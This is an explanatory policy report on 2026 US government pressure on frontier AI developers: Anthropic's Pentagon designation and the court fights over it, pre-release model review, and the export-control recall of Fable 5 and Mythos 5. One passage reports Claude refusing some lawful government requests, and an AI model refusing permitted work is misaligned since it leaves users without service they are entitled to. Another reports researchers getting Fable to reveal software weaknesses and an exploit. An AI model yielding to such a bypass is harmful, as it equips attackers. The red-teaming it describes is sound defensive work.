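# How government pressure shapes the openness and structure of frontier AI developers

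## Who the developers are, and what governments can press them to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training such a model takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of firms do it, most of them in the United States and China. Governments care about what these firms build, whom they sell it to and what they keep to themselves. To influence them, officials can pass laws, bar a supplier from contracts, restrict exports, ask to test a model before its release, or let a company know that refusal would have consequences. During 2026 the US government used most of these methods against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and some of them against its rivals. The effect of this pressure on developers' openness and the structure of their industry is harder to establish than the pressure itself, because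 the companies were also competing with one another and raising enormous sums at the time.

### The developers and their owners

Five American companies matter most in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta are listed and can pay for AI out of their advertising income. xAI is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public earlier in the year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

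OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit received 26%, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, and kept control, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring. Its share fell to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon holds roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

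Ownership and control are almost completely separate at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a company owned by the seven co-founders that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board. Amazon and Google own 14.7% and 13.7% after the share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but their shares carry no votes. The trust's independence is debatable. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

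A stake without votes can still come with a great deal of leverage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, points out that the two cloud companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and competes with both. Microsoft is in a similar position. It received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026) calculated in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

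China's developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are mostly private or "quasi-private" firms, to use the term from The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* They compete hard with one another, and the state has many ways to steer them.

The industry's structure means the number of developers, who owns them, and their ties to the firms that supply cloud computing and chips. It does not include coordination, which is when rivals decide together what each would otherwise decide alone, such as how to test a model, when to warn each other of an incident, or how fast to train the next system.

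### Three things called openness

People who complain that AI companies have become closed, or praise them for opening up, may have any of three things in mind.

- Public transparency is what a developer tells everyone about its models, tests, incidents and safety rules.
- Disclosure to government is what it tells or shows officials only, often in confidence.
- Access is who can use the model, and on what terms. It runs from a short list of approved customers, through a service that anyone can buy, to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

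Access to a model and disclosure to government can move in opposite directions. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model outperformed humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and for that reason released it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic also offered to work with the US government on the risk, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using the model by early June. Compared with earlier Claude models, which anyone could buy, access fell and disclosure to government rose, and a single score for openness would not have shown either change.

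### Four kinds of pressure

*General law* binds every company that falls within its terms. A legislature passes it, the text and usually the debate are public, and a company can challenge the statute or a regulator's use of it in court. In the United States, most of the binding rules written for frontier AI come from the states. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a California act, in force since January 2026, under which large developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about critical incidents. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law requires internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none of those bills has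 become law.

*Orders aimed at one company* leave the decision to a cabinet secretary or a department. One example is the supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars the supplier from certain contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that finding against Anthropic in March 2026 under two statutes. The law requires him to have reasons, but the public may learn them late and piecemeal. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court brief that he announced the decision first and found the rationale afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. His formal determination came four days after the announcement.

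Courts can review such an order, and how closely they look depends on the statute. A federal judge in California found one of the two designations to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether the secretary's determination was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, so the standard may change.

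Export-control directives, which forbid giving foreign persons access to a named technology, are harder for a company to challenge. According to The Cairo Review, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, the government gave no evidence or specifics about the weakness it believed it had found. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the department's decisions from the general statute on court review of agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims.

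*The government's power as a customer* does not depend on finding that a company has done anything wrong. Officials choose what to buy and on what terms, and they seldom publish their reasons for leaving a company out. A bidder can go to court claiming that an agency broke the procurement rules, but courts have little say over what the government should seek to buy. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, Harris and Cho report that four AI companies, including Anthropic, each won Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million in July 2025. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on its classified systems.

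The contract's ceiling was little more than 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Mint reports for Anthropic's first half of 2026. The larger threat is probably that the many private firms that sell to the government may drop a product their main customer distrusts. Harris and Cho find caution among contractors but also a surge in public use of Claude, so the commercial effect was mixed.

*Informal pressure* is a demand that officials back with a threat instead of a legal order. Anyone with leverage can apply it, and it leaves the least record. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory.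 Its head, Jay Clayton, said he had told Anthropic to help organisations whose systems Anthropic's AI agents had disturbed, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A company that wants a judge to review such a demand must first show that it was a demand, and a company that needs officials' goodwill has good reason not to try.

Pre-release review, the testing of a model by or for a government before the public can use it, falls between these categories. The White House calls its scheme voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned in July whether it was, and The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access to their advanced models. The White House finished the rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News'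 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that the large developers had read them and open-source developers mostly had not. A request to take part carries more weight when another department has recently restricted a competitor's model, so it seems fairer to count the scheme as informal pressure than as a free choice.

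China's government can use all four and relies heavily on the last. The Cairo Review lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and "administrative guidance", and argues that a state with so many ways to press a company has little need to seize it.

### How to tell pressure from rivalry

A developer that publishes less after a government threat may have changed because of the threat, or for some other reason. Three tests help to separate the cases:

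1. The change came after the pressure.
2. The company gave the pressure as a reason.
3. A comparable company that was not under the pressure did not change.

The first is necessary but proves very little, since almost everything a developer did in late 2026 came after some kind of pressure. The second is better, but companies have motives to mislead. They may not mention pressure from officials whose favour they need, or may blame officials for a decision they wanted to make anyway. The third is the most convincing but the hardest to apply, because there are only five large American developers to compare and all five have signed the same White House accord on AI safety, xAI through its parent SpaceX.

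Restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, clearly passes the first two tests, because it followed a government directive and Anthropic said so. The result on the third test is less clear, because OpenAI cannot serve as the company left alone. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Washington intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 within the same five weeks. The earlier decision to withhold Mythos fails the second test, because Anthropic gave the danger of misuse as its reason.

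Throughout this report, the main alternative explanation to government pressure is commercial competition. Companies hide their methods from competitors and take money from whoever can supply enough chips. Commercial needs could explain why Microsoft's share of OpenAI shrank, even though this happened during the months when Washington was pressing developers hardest. Ámbito recounts that OpenAI already needed more computing than Microsoft could provide and had gone to Microsoft's competitors for it. Microsoft gave no reason for the dilution. Based on Anthropic's own filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company with those beliefs would guard its research closely whatever officials did.

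Companies can also influence the government. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in 2026 for regulating the most capable models. Critics cited by The Next Web fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. If a developer asked for a rule and then complied with it, all three tests can be positive and still mislead about which side applied the pressure.

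### Main events, February to December 2026

- 27 February: President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation.
- 3 March: Hegseth made the formal determination under two statutes.
- 1 May: By this date the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on classified systems, without Anthropic.
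- June: Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- 30 June: The controls on both models ended.
- Summer: Washington intervened over the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, citing cyber risks.
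- August: The White House completed its testing framework and did not publish it.
- Late August: A federal judge in California ruled one of the two Anthropic designations unlawful.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the other, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.
- 29 September: Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits.
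- 4 October: Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report.
- 20 October: Seventeen former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling.
- 26 October: Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.
- 19 November: Anthropic went public at $83 a share.
- 3 December: The accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

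## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over two clauses in a usage policy. Within six months the president had banned the company from all federal work, and by autumn two courts had reached opposite results on largely the same facts. The litigation also made public the negotiators' emails and an internal Pentagon memo, so it is unusually easy to compare officials' stated reasons with their conduct.

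### The two limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the Northern District of California on 27 August. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its July 2025 contract with the company was to run for two years. The usage policy for the military was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what the military asked the model to do.

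In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the law on surveillance was inadequate because legislators had not foreseen what AI makes possible, and only new law could remove that objection. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake, though better models might resolve this.

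On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's. Amodei kept exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on democratic governments' use of AI, and Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

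### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. It is hard to believe both threats, since they imply that Claude is both dangerous and necessary.

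Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon that already depended on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the handover. A little over an hour later Hegseth told his department to make the designation. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

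The paperwork came afterwards, starting on Monday 2 March with a four-page memo that contains the government's whole rationale. Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

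### What the designation did to other customers

A supply-chain-risk designation is fairly narrow in law. The older of the two statutes that Hegseth used lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons. It applies to contractors who build or supply those systems, but does not require them to stop using the supplier's product in the rest of their business, and it does not bind other agencies. Hegseth's announcement went much further by banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported that ban.

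Customers had to respond to the announcement before any court had examined it. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Several law firms suggested that defence contractors might be wise to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and might have to re-engineer products already built partly with Claude.

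Anthropic predicted that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown that spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures by then. The forecast, which came from a company that needed to show harm, has therefore never been properly tested.

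Under the surviving designation, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but the department has already asked contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well. For a small supplier, the cheapest way to sign the certification honestly may be to avoid Claude altogether, even in work the designation does not cover.

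### Why two courts heard the case

Congress gave each of the two statutes that Hegseth used its own definition and its own route to court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Reach of the exclusion | Pentagon national security systems | An agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
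| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost, 25 September |

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit and no other court may hear them. Anthropic therefore filed there on 9 March, and on the same day sued in the district court in California over section 3252, the president's order and Hegseth's announcement.

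Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the outcome of the case in Washington.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two orders meant that defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk explained at the time. The same three judges heard argument on 19 May and asked for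 more briefs two days later.

Lin's final ruling in August cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently blocked agencies from carrying out the president's order. A week later Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, which was still in force, so the statement correctly described the department's own contracts, even though it sounded like defiance of a federal judge.

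The D.C. Circuit then upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that section 3252 might require a bad motive, as Lin had ruled, but held that the newer 2018 act does not. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took that phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, a developer can create a supply-chain risk openly and with good intentions by training a model to decline certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

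Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the September decision was still the most recent ruling on section 4713. The permanent injunction in California also stood, and National Law Review was aware of no further action there as of October. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts, but the government could not enforce the wider ban.

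### The retaliation claim

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its speech. Lin applied a three-part test: the speech must be protected, the punishment must be enough to silence "a person of ordinary firmness", and the speech must have been a substantial reason for the punishment. If a company shows all three, the government must prove it would have done the same anyway.

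Most of Lin's evidence on motive came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two usage limits had already been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and raised Anthropic's clearance. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the disagreement became public.

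The government replied that a silent refusal would have brought the same result. Lin rejected this partly because the government's own lawyers had said that the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing on 27 February would not have prevented the designation, and Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot be the whole explanation. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, had called a deal "very close" the day after the designation, and by April were discussing cooperation on Mythos.

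Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the department considered essential, rather than to the company's support for regulating AI. That finding addresses a narrower complaint than the one Lin upheld. She counted both Anthropic's general advocacy and its public explanation of its two limits as protected speech, and Michael's memo describes the company as untrustworthy mostly because of the public quarrel.

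The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one department's decision to keep a product out of its own supply chain, which a refused contract term could explain. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott of unrelated business. A dispute over contract terms explains neither, and the government barely tried to defend the boycott. The courts do disagree about the narrow designation, since both versions of it rest on the same memo and the same events. Lin's account seems stronger on that point because she directly addresses the memo's complaints about the press, which are hard to read as complaints about a contract.

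The courts also disagreed about procedure. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin reasoned that Anthropic would have cleared this up if it had been given a chance to reply beforehand, so denying it that chance violated due process. The D.C. Circuit found the notice and the later opportunity to object sufficient, and treated the department's failure to follow the 2018 act's procedure as harmless.

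### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses the military may make of its product. The armed forces answer to an elected president, and Congress and the courts decide what the forces may lawfully do. A supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgment for theirs, and voters cannot remove the supplier. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

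The dispute also has a practical side, because a language model, unlike most military equipment, can decline instructions. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on that call even if Anthropic always granted the exception. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers said at a July hearing that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would inspect hardware.

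The incidents behind this worry were minor. One refusal occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of the model while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object. But the D.C. Circuit's lenient standard did not require the department to prove that Claude had ever failed in combat.

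The argument from authority is a very good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. It is less clear that the argument also justifies a designation. The government said that ending its own contract would leave Claude in subcontractors' systems. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not raised the problem. The argument from authority also does not support forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its payroll department.

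### What rivals accepted, and who backed Anthropic

Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Hegseth's January order applied to that deal and to the later agreements with Google and xAI, so all three companies probably accepted "any lawful use" in some form.

The contracts may still differ in detail. Amodei told his staff on 27 February that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the Northern District of California describes. This suggests OpenAI had negotiated some kind of safeguard. His low opinion of it deserves some caution, since he was writing about a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon as a customer.

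Employees of rival developers supported Anthropic more readily than the companies did. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians also supported the company. The only outside brief supporting the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. No rival developer filed under its own name in the Washington case, although four technology trade associations did. A company might have stayed out because it feared the Pentagon, or because it had just won the work Anthropic lost.

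### The effect on use limits and public criticism

Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Kelley quotes a source in federal contracting who said in April that companies feared officials would hold their public stances against them. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the August ruling because it removed uncertainty. The September ruling brought the uncertainty back, and CCIA, another trade group that had filed in support of Anthropic, called it troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

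Lin did not have to find that fear had changed anyone's behaviour. The legal test she applied was whether the punishment would silence an ordinary speaker, which the government did not contest. Anthropic itself kept both of its limits, sued, and continued to speak out. However, it had an injunction for most of that time, and a smaller developer might not have been able to afford the lawsuit.

The three tests of attribution provide only weak evidence that Anthropic's treatment changed its rivals' behavior. OpenAI's deal came after the ultimatum and the ban, so it passes the test of timing. But Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, they were already willing to accept the Pentagon's terms before the designation, and may just have wanted the business. In Lin's account of the record, no rival gives Anthropic's treatment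 as its reason. The January order covered every company selling AI to the Pentagon, so there is no exempt supplier to compare them with. The ban may well have made rivals more cautious, but outsiders could not detect this if a company responded by deciding not to publish a limit.

The September ruling could have a more lasting effect than the ban. Katsas relied on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and quoted Amodei on the "identity, character, values, and personality" that this training produces. According to National Law Review, agencies could now use the 2018 act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests, and perhaps to publish less about the refusals that remain.

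The Pentagon also changed its own buying and now uses several AI developers. Michael said in May that the department had depended on a single AI supplier for its classified systems and would "never again" do so, according to Kelley. He gave that dependence as the reason for the change, so the link between the dispute and the shape of the market is fairly direct here. The Pentagon can now do without any one developer more easily, which gives the next developer less leverage to insist on a limit.

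## Government review and recall of new models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the Pentagon, which could refuse to buy Claude but could not stop others from using it. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department barred all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before the release, but this voluntary review did not prevent the compulsory order.

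### What developers hand over for testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the early ones. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers give the centre access to models before public release, often supplying versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, some in classified settings, and the centre can keep testing after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

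The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The centre still published some findings, and in June Gizmodo described it as sharing information with the public about what models could do. By August it had stopped doing so, and members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

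By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money, which it needs. Reports of its annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million.

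### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, having called off a signing ceremony the month before. Technology executives had reportedly objected to the earlier draft, and the final one was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review that works roughly as follows:

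1. Officials build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. The developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
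4. The developer and officials choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Everything the developer does here is voluntary. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

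The order does not require anyone to publish the benchmark, the threshold or the results, although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers. It has no procedure for a model that performs badly. Officials cannot use the order to forbid a release, because it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and a developer cannot go to court to enforce the 30-day limit, because the order creates no enforceable rights. After a bad result, the two sides would have to negotiate, and officials could draw on their other legal powers, which the order leaves intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

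The White House's unpublished framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to people the White House briefed in August (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Open-weight models were exempt, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day after Axios that officials were considering including them. The exemption is odd on safety grounds because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

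People who agree on little else about AI policy objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about burdensome regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". According to Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Secrecy may also weaken the scheme because a company that has not seen the rules has little reason to volunteer.

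Two members of Congress have proposed rules for what happens after a model does badly in review. Their American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would make NSA review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government missed its deadline. This would be the kind of licensing that Trump disclaimed in his order, although companies would know the procedure in advance.

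### Did the developers write the thresholds?

Under the order, the NSA director decides which models the scheme covers, and only officials are named as people to consult. The text does not support a more serious charge against the scheme, that the companies under review helped make that decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, a post on the website of the AI vendor Enterprise DNA, repeats a TechTimes report that five developers were designing the thresholds together with the government. The post also wrongly describes notification as mandatory.

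Developers helped shape the rest of the scheme. The order tells officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". The White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans about a month before the signing, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The best first-hand evidence is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company statement of 30 June. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. It listed the bodies involved as the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

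So companies under review helped to shape the review. They may also have influenced the threshold, since officials who consult developers about a test could easily pick up their views on where to set the threshold. Outsiders cannot check this because the benchmark is classified.

### The request to limit Mythos

The White House had already tried to influence who could use Anthropic's most capable models. In the spring Anthropic was sharing an early version of Mythos with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. When the company planned to add about 70 more, the White House objected. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

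The objection about computing power suggests that officials were partly protecting their own access to the model. The objection was also informal pressure, since the June directive was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

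On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. They did not find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

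Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, found a narrower way around them. Their technique got Fable to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, Anthropic now needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restrictions covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check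 users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The two sides began talking almost at once. Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

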